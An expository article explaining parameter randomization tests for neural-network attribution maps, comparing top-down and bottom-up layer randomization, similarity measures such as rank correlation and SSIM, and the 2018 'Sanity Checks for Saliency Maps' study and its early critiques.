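# Top-down and bottom-up randomization of neural networks as tests of whether explanations depend on learned parameters

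## How a parameter randomization test works

A parameter randomization test checks whether a method for explaining a neural network's outputs depends on the parameters the network learned in training. A researcher uses the method to explain one output of a trained network, replaces some or all of the learned parameters with random values, and explains the same output again. If the method depends on them, the second explanation should differ from the first. If the two are nearly the same, the method relies on something else, such as the input image or the network's architecture. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) gave the test its usual form, and later papers often call it the model parameter randomization test (MPRT).

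Researchers need indirect tests of this kind because there are generally no correct explanations to compare against, as Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Visual inspection is a poor substitute, since an edge detector, an image-processing routine that uses no trained network, can produce pictures much like those of some explanation methods.

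### A network as a chain of layers

A feed-forward neural network is a chain of functions, one per layer:

$$f = f_L \circ f_{L-1} \circ \dots \circ f_1$$

The input $x$, say the pixel values of a photograph, enters at $f_1$, the bottom layer. The result goes on to $f_2$ and so on up to $f_L$, the top layer, whose output is a list of scores, one for each class that the network can recognize. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write out what happens inside. A typical layer takes the vector $z$ from the layer below and computes

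$$f_l(z) = \phi(W_l z + b_l)$$

where $W_l$ is a matrix of weights, $b_l$ a vector of biases and $\phi$ a fixed nonlinear function. In image networks $\phi$ is usually the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The top layer leaves $\phi$ out. Convolutional layers, which slide small filters over an image, fit the same formula once one rearranges the image into columns.

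Training changes only the $W_l$ and $b_l$ (and, in some networks, a few similar variables that rescale the signals between layers). It starts from random values and adjusts them step by step to bring the scores closer to the right answers on a large set of labeled examples. What the network has learned about birds or handwritten digits is therefore stored in those numbers. Training doesn't change the architecture, which consists of the number and size of the layers, the connections between them and the choice of $\phi$. The test relies on this division, because overwriting the weights removes what the network has learned and leaves the architecture in place.

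### Attribution maps and the methods that produce them

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a vector with one number $a_i$ per input feature, where $a_i$ is the contribution of feature $x_i$ to the prediction. For an image, these numbers can be drawn as a picture, called an attribution map, saliency map or heatmap. Adebayo and colleagues, for example, fed a photograph of a junco, a small songbird, to Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. The map for the class "junco" has a score at every pixel. If the bird's pixels are bright and the rest are dark, a viewer will probably conclude that the network recognized the bird by its body and not by the background. A randomization test checks whether the map gives any grounds for that conclusion.

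Attribution methods differ in how they arrive at the scores. Let $S(x)$ be the score of the class under explanation. The simplest method takes the gradient,

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

which measures how much the score reacts to a tiny change in each pixel. A common version, which goes by the name Saliency, takes the largest absolute value over a pixel's red, green and blue channels. Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the pixel values, element by element: $x \odot \partial S/\partial x$.

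Both have trouble where the score has flattened out. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable example, $F(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$. Between $x=0$ and $x=2$ the function climbs from 0 to 1, but it is flat beyond $x=1$, so the gradient at $x=2$ is zero and the only feature there is gets no credit. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input $\bar x$ (for images, usually a black one) to the actual input:

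$$E_{\text{IG}}(x) = (x - \bar x) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla S\big(\bar x + \alpha (x - \bar x)\big)\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the attribution is $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$, which equals the rise in the function. In general, the attributions sum to $S(x) - S(\bar x)$, a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 gradient evaluations approximates the integral.

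SmoothGrad, from Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, deals with the grainy look of gradient maps. It adds random noise to the input $N$ times, computes a map for each noisy copy and averages them:

$$E_{\text{SG}}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E(x + g_i), \qquad g_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here $E$ can be the plain gradient or another gradient-based method.

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Das and colleagues (2016) presented in *Grad-CAM*, stops short of the input. It takes the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer, each of which records where in the image one learned filter responded, and weights every map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it:

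$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad E_{\text{CAM}} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

with $Z$ the number of positions in a feature map. The result is coarse, because the last convolutional layer has far fewer positions than the image has pixels. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies it by a map from Guided Backpropagation to recover fine detail.

Guided Backpropagation itself looks like the gradient with one rule changed. To compute an ordinary gradient, a computer passes a signal $R$ backward from the output, and at each ReLU it blocks the signal wherever the unit was switched off on the forward pass. Guided Backpropagation also blocks every negative signal:

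$$R^{l} = \mathbf{1}[f^l > 0]\;\mathbf{1}[R^{l+1} > 0]\;R^{l+1}$$

Here $f^l$ is the unit's activation on the forward pass. The extra condition removes all evidence against the class.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a family of rules that start from the output score and share it out backward, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. Take a unit with relevance $R$ and inputs $x_i$ that arrive over weights $w_i$. The LRP-ε rule divides $R$ in proportion to the contributions $w_i x_i$, with a small constant ε in the denominator for numerical stability. In ReLU networks without biases it gives the same map as gradient × input, apart from the effect of ε. The LRP-β rule, as Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) state it in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, treats positive and negative contributions separately:

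$$R_i = R\left[(1+\beta)\frac{(w_i x_i)_+}{\sum_k (w_k x_k)_+} - \beta\,\frac{(w_i x_i)_-}{\sum_k (w_k x_k)_-}\right]$$

With $\beta = 0$, only the positive contributions count, as in the LRP-z⁺ rule. If the contributions are 3, 1 and −1 and the relevance to distribute is 1, LRP-ε assigns roughly 1, 0.33 and −0.33, while LRP-z⁺ assigns 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Researchers classify Guided Backpropagation and several LRP rules as modified backpropagation methods because they replace the rule for passing the signal back through the network.

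### The procedure

With a trained network $f$ and an attribution method $\Phi$ in hand, the test runs as follows.

1. Choose an input $x$ and a class $y$, and compute the map $e = \Phi(f, x, y)$ from the trained network.
2. Overwrite the parameters of one or more layers with random draws, which gives a damaged network $\hat f$.
3. Apply the same method to the same input and the same class: $\hat e = \Phi(\hat f, x, y)$.
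4. Compute a similarity score $\rho(e, \hat e)$.
5. Randomize a further layer and go back to step 3, until no trained layer is left.
6. Repeat for many inputs, average the scores, and plot them against the layers randomized so far.

Step 3 keeps the class fixed because the randomized network will often give its highest score to a different class. A map for that class could differ from the original map merely because it explains a different output.

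We can work through the test by hand on a linear model with two inputs, $f(x) = 3x_1 - x_2$, at $x = (2, 4)$. The gradient is $(3, -1)$. Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline both give $(6, -4)$, which sums to the output, 2. Adebayo and colleagues print half that value for Integrated Gradients in the linear case. This violates completeness, but a constant factor doesn't affect the test. If we replace the weights with random ones, such as −0.5 and 1, the gradient becomes $(-0.5, 1)$ and the product becomes $(-1, 4)$, so both explanations change. A method that returned the input as its explanation would give $(2, 4)$ both times. If the input were a photograph, a viewer might still find this method's map fairly convincing, because it would be the photograph itself.

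Running the test on a real network involves several choices. For a small convolutional network, Adebayo and colleagues drew the new weights from a truncated normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01, and their results still held when they used a uniform distribution instead. Inception v3 has too many layers to randomize one at a time, so they reset the filter weights, biases and normalization variables block by block, in 17 stages. Binder and colleagues did something similar with ResNet-50, another image classifier, and averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), a shorter paper that preceded Adebayo and colleagues' main study, used 200 images per dataset and drew a band of one standard deviation around each curve. Hedström and colleagues summarize each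 curve by the area under it and interpret a smaller area as greater dependence on the weights.

### Which layers to randomize

Steps 2 and 5 do not specify which layers to randomize first. Researchers have used four schemes, which the table shows for a four-layer network, with layers numbered from bottom to top.

| Scheme | Random at step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-down | 4 | 4, 3 | 4, 3, 2 | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
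| Bottom-up | 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Independent | only 4 | only 3 | only 2 | only 1 |
| Full | 1, 2, 3, 4 | – | – | – |

The independent scheme restores each layer to its trained values before randomizing the next, so each score reflects the randomization of a single layer. Adebayo and colleagues call the top-down order "cascading" and the bottom-up order "reverse cascading". Terms used elsewhere can confuse newcomers. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for instance, describes a top-down test as starting at the "deepest" layers, meaning those furthest from the input, and moving to shallower ones.

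Top-down and bottom-up randomization begin with the same network, the trained one, and end with the same kind of network, a fully random one. If a researcher reuses the same random values for each layer, the end networks are identical. Only the stages in between differ, and they differ completely. Write $r_l$ for layer $l$ with random weights. After two steps the top-down network is

$$r_4 \circ r_3 \circ f_2 \circ f_1$$

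and the bottom-up network is

$$f_4 \circ f_3 \circ r_2 \circ r_1$$

The partly randomized top-down and bottom-up networks each keep the trained layers that the other has lost. In the top-down network, the photograph still passes through trained filters first, and random layers then combine the filters' outputs. In the bottom-up network, random filters process the photograph first, so the trained upper layers get inputs unlike any they received in training. A method whose maps depend mainly on the lower layers may therefore show a long flat similarity curve under top-down randomization and an early drop under bottom-up randomization.

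### Comparing two maps

The test needs a number for how alike two maps are. One common choice is the Spearman rank correlation. It replaces every score by its rank within the map and computes the correlation of the ranks:

$$\rho_S(A, B) = \frac{\sigma_{R(A)R(B)}}{\sigma_{R(A)}\,\sigma_{R(B)}}$$

$R(A)$ and $R(B)$ are the ranks. The numerator is their covariance, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations. The value runs from −1 for reversed orders through 0 for unrelated ones to 1 for identical ones. Adebayo and colleagues chose this measure in the shorter paper because people mostly use attribution maps to see which parts of the input matter more than others, which depends on rank.

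Rank correlation takes no account of where pixels lie in relation to each other. The structural similarity index (SSIM), which comes from the assessment of image quality, compares two maps patch by patch:

$$\text{SSIM}(A,B) = \frac{C_1 + 2\,m_A m_B}{C_1 + m_A^2 + m_B^2}\cdot\frac{C_2 + 2\,\sigma_{AB}}{C_2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}$$

Here $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the mean scores in the patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances, and $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance. $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that keep the fractions stable. The first factor compares average brightness and the second compares pattern. Two identical patches score 1. The second factor is close to zero when the covariance is zero. This happens when randomization has changed the map, but also when the maps are noisy. The score for a whole map is the average over its patches. Adebayo and colleagues used patches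 5 pixels wide. They added a third measure, the correlation between histograms of gradients, which summarize edge directions in cells of 16 by 16 pixels.

A comparison of real gradient maps for 50 images with maps of pure Gaussian noise shows how unrelated maps score on these measures. The average scores were 0.0003 for SSIM, −0.0016 for the edge histograms, and within 0.0005 of zero for rank correlation. A score near zero therefore means that the second map resembles the first no more than noise does. Intermediate scores are harder to interpret and depend on the measure. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, for example, the Pearson correlation, which uses the attribution scores themselves instead of their ranks, was higher than the rank correlation for the same randomized network.

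SSIM also requires both maps to be on a common scale, while ranks do not change when one multiplies a map by a positive constant. Adebayo and colleagues rescaled every map to lie between −1 and 1. Binder and colleagues object that this ties the scale to the most extreme pixel, which varies erratically from map to map. They divide instead by the root of the mean squared score,

$$\tilde e_{h,w} = e_{h,w} \Big/ \Big(\tfrac{1}{HW}\textstyle\sum_{h',w'} e_{h',w'}^2\Big)^{1/2}$$

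where $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the map. The typical distance of a score from zero is then 1 for every method, and zero keeps its meaning of "no contribution".

The treatment of signs can matter more than any of this. A signed map distinguishes pixels that raised the class score from pixels that lowered it, while an absolute map keeps only the size of each pixel's score. For example, if four pixels have scores of 4, −3, 2 and −1 before randomization and −4, −3, 2 and 1 after it, the absolute maps are identical, with a rank correlation of 1. Comparing them would suggest that randomizing the weights had no effect. But the signed maps have a rank correlation of −0.2, and the first pixel has changed from the strongest evidence for the class to the strongest evidence against it.

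Whether to keep the signs of attribution values depends on the method. For gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, the sign shows whether a pixel counted for or against the class, so removing it loses information. Hedström and colleagues take absolute values for Saliency and SmoothGrad, where they hold that the sign doesn't indicate importance. They keep only positive values for Grad-CAM and leave the signs unchanged for all other methods.

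### A pass mark or a ranking

Researchers draw two different conclusions from the resulting curves. One is whether the method passes or fails, based on whether its map depends on the weights at all. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presents the test this way, as a necessary condition that even the most naive explanation method should satisfy. *SUNY* (2023), which proposes an explanation method for convolutional networks, is a typical example. It randomizes the image classifier VGG16 from the top down, shows how the maps of an example photograph change, and concludes that the method passes.

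Passing the test establishes little by itself, since a program that printed fresh random numbers for every pixel would also pass. A failure is more informative, because a map that stays the same when all the weights are random cannot help anyone debug the network or find out what it learned. Deciding whether a method passes also takes judgment. Adebayo and colleagues expect the two outputs to "differ substantially" but set no cutoff, so one reader can count a score of 0.4 at the end of the curve as a pass and another as a failure.

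The other conclusion is a ranking, in which the best method is the one whose similarity falls fastest or furthest. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) compares its own variant of gradient × input with the original and presents the variant's being "much more sensitive" to randomization as an advantage. Such comparisons assume that a quicker drop means a more faithful explanation, a premise that Hedström and colleagues attribute to the 2018 paper. That paper plots the curves of many methods side by side, but it states its conclusions as passes and failures and describes the tests as checks to run before using a method.

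Ranking methods by their scores requires much more than deciding whether each one passes. Suppose that randomizing the top layer lowers the similarity score to 0.1 for one method and to 0.3 for another. The first method is better only if a correct explanation of the partly randomized network would have changed at least that much, and nobody knows how much it should have changed, because most of the network is still trained. Noise, scaling and the handling of signs can also make the two methods' scores incomparable. Binder and colleagues accept the test as a binary check but reject it as a way to choose between methods that pass. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reach a similar position from different experiments. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both passed their modified version of the test, and Yona and Greenfeld saw this as no reason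 to prefer either method.

A fully random network is enough to judge whether an explanation depends on learned parameters. Top-down and bottom-up randomization both end with one, so a researcher who looks only at the end of the curve will reach the same verdict with either. The order matters for areas under the curve and rankings by speed of decline, because these depend on the intermediate stages. It also matters if a researcher reaches a verdict by eye partway through.

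## 2018: the first tests randomize from the output downward

### A conjecture about the lower layers

Both 2018 papers start randomizing at the output layer. Adebayo, Gilmer, Goodfellow and Kim, then at Google Brain, presented the shorter one at a workshop of ICLR, a machine learning conference. They report that networks with random weights gave explanations similar to those of trained networks, both visually and by rank correlation. They suspect that the explanations mostly reflect what the lower layers compute, which would make the order of randomization matter.

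To make this precise, they split the network into two parts, $f(g(x;\gamma);\theta)$. The lower layers compute $g$ with weights $\gamma$, and the upper layers compute $f$ with weights $\theta$. The conjecture is that an explanation has the form

$$E(x) \propto h\big(g(x;\gamma)\big)$$

where $h$ stands for the details of the attribution method. The upper weights $\theta$ do not appear on the right-hand side, so overwriting them should do nothing to the map.

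Adebayo and colleagues also argue that a network's architecture is a strong prior, meaning that even untrained lower layers pick up much of the low-level structure of an image. They cite Saxe and colleagues, who found in 2011 that a simple linear classifier worked surprisingly well on features from convolutional networks with random weights. They also cite Alain and Bengio, who got a test error of only 2 percent on handwritten digits using features from a small random network. The best of those features came from just after the first layer.

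These two ideas lead to different predictions. If the maps depend on the lower layers and training matters there, a top-down curve should fall only in its last few steps. If random lower layers work nearly as well as trained ones, the maps should change little in either order, even once the whole network is random. The workshop paper has top-down and independent randomization but no bottom-up run, so only the last steps of its curves help distinguish the two ideas.

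Taken literally, the conjecture can't be right for the plain gradient. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x} = \left(\frac{\partial g}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial f}{\partial g}$$

and the second factor depends on $\theta$. New upper weights mix the derivatives of the lower layers in new proportions. What could survive is the rough location of the large values, if the first factor is large around the same edges and textures whatever the mixture.

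The experiments fit this weaker version fairly well. Adebayo and colleagues took ImageNet photographs from ten classes and randomized Inception v3 from the top. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM showed no change however much of the network they randomized. The gradient and Integrated Gradients lost some rank correlation at first, then held steady through the middle blocks. The plain gradient changed more than any other method as the randomization approached the lower layers, which surprised the team. Two small networks trained on handwritten digits gave similar results.

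Sundararajan and Taly (2018) soon objected, in a note about the workshop paper, that the high scores of Integrated Gradients came from taking absolute values and counting black pixels, which score zero under any weights. In response, the longer paper also reports rank correlations for signed maps.

### The networks and measures in the longer paper

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* appeared at NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, in December 2018, with Michael Muelly and Moritz Hardt as additional authors. Adebayo and colleagues borrow the logic of statistical randomization tests, which compare a real experiment with an artificially scrambled one. Besides scrambling the weights, they run a separate data randomization test. They shuffle the labels of the training images, train a new network on them and compare its maps with those of the network trained on the correct labels.

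The largest model in the main experiments is Inception v3, which ranks the correct class among its top five for 93.9 percent of ImageNet test images. Randomization proceeds in 17 stages, from the logits (the raw class scores) through 11 blocks of mixed filters to five convolutional layers near the input.

The small networks classify 28-by-28-pixel images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (clothing). One is a convolutional network with two layers of 5-by-5 filters (32 in the first and 64 in the second), a fully connected layer of 1,024 units and ten outputs. It reaches 99.2 percent accuracy on the MNIST test set. The other is a multilayer perceptron, a network without convolutions, with layers of 2,500, 1,500 and 10 units and 98.7 percent accuracy. Its architecture doesn't encode which pixels are neighbors, so it offers some check on whether a result comes from convolution.

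Adebayo and colleagues computed the rank correlation for every network, once with absolute values and once with signed values. They used SSIM and the edge histograms only on the ImageNet maps, because both measures suit natural photographs better than the artificial structure of digits on a black background. They computed both measures on signed values.

### Results by method

The gradient map changed under top-down randomization, and so did the Grad-CAM map. Adebayo and colleagues count both methods as passing.

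Whether Grad-CAM passes depends on the similarity measure. On Inception v3, its SSIM curve is at the top of the plot, clustered with those of Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the two methods that fail. The paper mentions this in a caption but doesn't discuss it. A reader who saw only the SSIM plot would probably conclude that Grad-CAM fails too. Grad-CAM's coarseness may partly explain the high SSIM. A map with only a few positions, enlarged to the size of the photograph, is nearly uniform within a patch 5 pixels wide, and SSIM gives two nearly uniform patches of similar brightness a high score.

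According to the conference version, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM show no change in any network or dataset, however much Adebayo and colleagues degrade the model. In one test, they took Inception v4, a larger relative of Inception v3, trained to estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the bones, and randomized all its weights. The Guided Backpropagation maps of the same X-ray before and after are virtually indistinguishable, even though the randomized network has learned nothing about bones.

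Adebayo and colleagues later withdrew part of this claim. In the repository with the paper's code, they state that Guided Backpropagation is invariant to the weights of the higher layers, but that its map becomes distorted once the randomization reaches the lower ones. They hold that the findings are unchanged overall because the map from a fully random network still looks a lot like the input. This is weaker than the original claim, because the test compares the random network's map with the trained network's map, and a map can resemble the input while differing from the trained network's map. The corrected result also fits the first half of the workshop paper's conjecture better than the second, since training in the lower layers evidently makes some difference to the map.

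The reported insensitivity of Guided Grad-CAM deserves less confidence than that of Guided Backpropagation. A Guided Grad-CAM map is the product of the Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation maps, so it should change if the Grad-CAM map changes and the Guided Backpropagation map doesn't. One of the three NeurIPS reviewers of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues noticed that the Guided Grad-CAM pictures looked identical, pixel for pixel, to the Guided Backpropagation pictures beside them, even in a corner where Grad-CAM was zero, and suspected an error. The reviewer was commenting on the submitted version, and Adebayo and colleagues may have fixed the error before publication.

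With Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, the outline of the bird is still recognizable in the absolute-value maps of the junco after several blocks of randomization. The absolute rank correlation, SSIM and the edge histograms all reflect this resemblance, but the signed rank correlation drops to zero almost as soon as the top layers are random. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people can't distinguish two networks with the same architecture and very different weights by comparing such maps by eye.

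The sudden drop in the signed score has a simple cause, which limits what one can learn from it. The class score is a weighted sum of the features $h_k$ that the layers below the top compute, plus a constant, so its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x} = \sum_k w_k \frac{\partial h_k}{\partial x}$$

If we replace the top weights $w_k$ with draws from a distribution symmetric around zero, any set of draws is as likely as the same set with all its signs reversed. Reversing the signs of the weights reverses the signs of the whole map, which reverses the rank order and changes a correlation of, for example, 0.3 to −0.3. The expected signed rank correlation is therefore exactly zero. The same holds for gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, since both are linear in the top weights. On Inception v3, the signed curves of all three methods coincide.

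The signed score therefore falls to zero at the first step, even though every layer below the top still has its trained weights. The remaining 16 stages then can't show how much the method depends on the lower layers. The absolute score doesn't cancel this way, because a map and its negative have the same absolute values.

### One layer at a time

Top-down randomization is cumulative, so if a map changes at the tenth stage, the cause could be the tenth block alone or its combination with the nine random blocks above it. Adebayo and colleagues therefore also randomized layers independently, to isolate how much an explanation depends on each layer and to compare the higher layers with the lower ones.

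"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" reports that randomizing one layer at a time gave results that correspond to those of the top-down runs. The Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed almost unchanged whichever layer was randomized, and the gradient × input and Integrated Gradients maps still showed the structure of the input. The main text gives no numbers for this experiment and doesn't rank the layers, so it describes only in general terms how the maps depend on higher and lower layers.

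Independent randomization also overlaps with the other two schemes, because randomizing only the top layer is the first stage of a top-down run and randomizing only the bottom layer is the first stage of a bottom-up run. The 2018 experiments thus included one stage of the bottom-up order. For Guided Backpropagation, the result at that stage is hard to reconcile with the later correction. If the map stays nearly the same when only the bottom layer is random, it's not obvious why it becomes distorted when top-down randomization reaches the lower layers. The distortion may require several random layers at once, or the original independent result may have had the same fault as the original top-down result. Adebayo and colleagues describe the correction only in general terms, so either explanation is possible.

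### A bottom-up run in the appendix

Adebayo and colleagues had also run the test from the bottom up by 2018. The result is the first of five panels in the last figure of the appendix, captioned only "Reverse Cascading Randomization". They don't name the network, dataset or similarity measure for this panel, although they name MNIST for the panels next to it, and they never discuss the result in the text.

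Adebayo and colleagues probably included the panel because of peer review. The reviewer who had doubts about Guided Grad-CAM also asked what would happen if they randomized the layers from input to output, whether the classifier layer would still matter most, and how LRP and DeepLIFT would fare. (DeepLIFT is an attribution method that compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input.) Two of the other panels show top-down results on MNIST for LRP and DeepLIFT, one panel with absolute values and the other without. The remaining two cover a method that finds important regions by perturbing the image.

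Top-down randomization always starts with the classifier layer, so a sharp drop at the first step has two possible explanations. The top layer may matter more to the map than other layers do, or the map may change sharply whenever any one layer becomes random. A bottom-up run helps to distinguish them. If the map changes just as sharply when only the first convolutional layer is random, the top layer has no special role. If the map hardly changes until randomization reaches the top, the top layer matters more than the others. The results discussed in the paper can't distinguish between these explanations, because they all come from top-down or independent randomization.

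Adebayo and colleagues also do not explain why they start at the top. They describe the procedure as destroying the learned weights from the top layers down, then report the results. The order does not affect a conclusion based on the fully random network, but it determines most of the curve for a method like Guided Backpropagation, whose map depends on the lower layers and not the upper ones.

### Why untrained networks produce maps that look right

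Adebayo and colleagues give two reasons why a map can look sensible without depending on what the network learned. One applies to gradient × input and similar methods. They kept a photograph $x$ fixed, replaced the gradient with random vectors $u$ and $v$, and compared $x \odot u$ with $x \odot v$. The products resembled each other even when the random vectors changed drastically, because the photograph dominated both.

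For example, four pixels with values $x = (10, 8, 1, 0)$ might have two unrelated "gradients", $u = (0.6, -0.9, 0.7, 0.4)$ and $v = (0.8, 0.5, -0.9, -0.3)$. Multiplying each gradient by the pixel values gives $(6, -7.2, 0.7, 0)$ and $(8, 4, -0.9, 0)$. The absolute values of these products have a rank correlation of 0.8, because the two bright pixels rank highest in both and the black pixel ranks last. With signs, the rank correlation is only 0.2. Adebayo and colleagues cautiously infer that methods of this kind "could conceivably mostly return the input" when the gradients look like noise.

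Another NeurIPS reviewer of Adebayo and colleagues accepted the effect but blamed a different fault. Any product with the input treats zero as special, so black pixels can never count as evidence. That makes some sense for digits, where black means no stroke, but in a photograph there is no reason to treat black differently from gray or white. The evidence in the submission came from MNIST, whose images are mostly black. The published experiment uses ImageNet photographs, which makes it harder to attribute the effect to black backgrounds alone.

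The other account concerns edges. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps for images of a junco, an ear of corn and a wheaten terrier with the output of an edge detector and found a strong resemblance. Guided Backpropagation and its variants, which barely responded to randomization, were the closest to the edge detector by SSIM. Multiplying a photograph by its edge map also gave pictures much like the maps from these methods. Adebayo and colleagues warn of confirmation bias, since a bird's edges lie on the bird and a viewer who expects the network to rely on the bird will accept them as an explanation.

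To show where the edges could come from, they analyze the smallest convolutional network they can. It slides one 3-by-3 filter $w$ over a gray image, applies the ReLU $\sigma$ and adds everything up:

$$l(x) = \sum_{i,j} \sigma\big((w * x)_{ij}\big)$$

Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 where the filter's response is positive or zero and 0 where it is negative. Away from the border of the image, the gradient at a pixel is then

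$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km}$$

The pixel values affect this formula only through the pattern of ones and zeros in the 3-by-3 neighborhood. In a uniform region all nine entries are the same, so the gradient is constant. It equals the sum of the filter weights if the units are on, and zero if they are off. At an edge the pattern is mixed, so the sum includes only some of the weights and the gradient takes a different value.

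One can see this in a single row of pixels, 4, 4, 4, 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, with a filter of three arbitrary, untrained weights, $w_{-1} = 1$, $w_0 = 0.5$ and $w_1 = -1$. The response at pixel $i$ is $x_{i+1} + 0.5x_i - x_{i-1}$, which is positive everywhere except at the fourth and fifth pixels, on either side of the edge. From the second pixel to the seventh, the gradient is 0.5, 1.5, 1, −1, −0.5, 0.5. It is 0.5 in both flat regions, although one is four times as bright as the other, and it varies only around the edge.

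In this derivation, an edge appears in the gradient only where the filter switches on or off. With three positive weights, every response in this row would be positive and the gradient would be flat. For deep networks, Adebayo and colleagues remark only that a similar principle may apply to stacked layers. Their formula covers the plain gradient, which passes their test on deep networks. For Guided Backpropagation, which fails the test, they have only pictures from the one-layer network.

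One reviewer of Adebayo and colleagues' paper called the analysis "rather hand wavy" and pointed out that the maps included many parts of the bird that were not edges. Another thought that edges might be the right answer, because a single filter with a ReLU and a sum is more or less an edge detector. A faithful explanation of such a network should show edges. This second objection is more serious because trained image networks use edges too, so resemblance to an edge detector alone can't show that a method ignores the network. The case against Guided Backpropagation therefore depends on the randomization test, which can show this.

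### What the authors claimed

Apart from its verdicts on single methods, *Sanity Checks* mainly claims that a method that fails is unfit for tasks that require faithfulness to the model or the data, such as finding bugs, spotting outliers or explaining which relationships the network has learned. The claim about data rests on the label-shuffling test, in which Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until they fitted more than 95 percent of the training images, which the networks could do only by memorizing them. The gradient maps changed substantially. The Guided Backpropagation maps changed visibly but still marked parts of the digit that a casual viewer would find plausible, and the maps of gradient × input and Integrated Gradients kept the shape of the digit while many signs flipped. A reviewer objected that the features that help a network classify an image may also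 help it memorize the image, in which case some similarity is legitimate. The parameter test is cleaner because this objection does not apply to random weights.

According to Adebayo and colleagues, every explanation method is unaffected by some changes to the model or the data, and a user should reject a method only when that insensitivity conflicts with the task. They allow that someone could learn about the architecture from a map that ignores the weights. Binder and colleagues later summarized the advice more bluntly, as a suggestion to discard methods whose maps keep a high SSIM under top-down randomization. That rule would also exclude Grad-CAM, which passed the 2018 paper's tests.

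Adebayo and colleagues didn't claim that methods passing the test give correct explanations, and they described their work as a stepping stone "rather than a verdict on existing methods". One reviewer asked for a summary of which methods to recommend. Another wanted the test to have a name and a single score, so that later papers could cite it and optimize for it. The same reviewer warned that the test can identify only bad explanations, and that optimizing for it wouldn't advance the field much.

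## 2018 to 2021: signs, tasks and methods that ignore upper layers

Between 2018 and 2021, several teams traced failures in randomization tests to how the maps were scored or which images were chosen. This casts doubt on what can be concluded from a failure, though failures are usually more informative than passes. Other teams explained why some methods do ignore a network's upper layers. Their explanation implies that these methods will score differently under top-down and bottom-up randomization.

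### Signs and black pixels

In a June 2018 note, Sundararajan and Taly dispute the workshop paper's claim that random networks give explanations similar to those of trained ones. Both had helped develop Integrated Gradients, and they discuss only that method, on MNIST. They try to show only that the workshop paper hadn't shown attribution methods to be untrustworthy, not that the methods are trustworthy.

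They attribute the high rank correlation in the analysis by Adebayo and colleagues to its use of absolute values and to black pixels. Black pixels score zero because Integrated Gradients multiplies by $x - \bar x$ and the baseline is black. Nearly 80 percent of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. In absolute-value maps these pixels all share the lowest rank, which alone produces a high rank correlation.

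We can work out the size of the effect. Suppose that a share $p$ of the pixels scores zero in both maps and that the remaining scores are positive and unrelated. For large maps, the rank correlation is then about

$$\rho_S \approx \frac{3p}{3p + (1-p)^2}$$

which gives 0.86 for $p = 0.5$ and 0.98 for $p = 0.8$. Sundararajan and Taly ran a simulation with random vectors of 784 entries, the size of an MNIST image, and likewise got more than 0.8 when half the entries were zero in both. On MNIST, a score close to 1 therefore doesn't show that two networks have similar attributions for the digit itself.

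Sundararajan and Taly then computed the correlation over only the non-black pixels and averaged it over 50 images. It dropped sharply once the output layer was randomized, then leveled off at about 0.4. The remaining correlation comes from the image. When they multiplied a digit by each of two random vectors instead of the gradients, the average correlation between the products was 0.424, so 0.4 is roughly the lowest score to expect on this measure. When the attributions kept their signs, the correlation over all pixels fell to zero.

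The pictures also changed once positive and negative scores had separate color channels. Parts of a handwritten 8 switched from positive to negative during the randomization, and attributions that had covered whole strokes broke into disjointed pieces. The sum of the attributions shrank toward zero because the score for the original class did. Ordinary heatmaps hide this shrinkage because the software rescales every picture to the full brightness range.

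Adebayo and colleagues replied in the longer paper, to which the workshop paper's abstract now refers readers. They added signed correlations and did not class Integrated Gradients or gradient × input as either passing or failing. They did not adopt the restriction to non-black pixels. In response to the objection about lost magnitudes, they argued that properties like completeness don't affect how people perceive the pictures.

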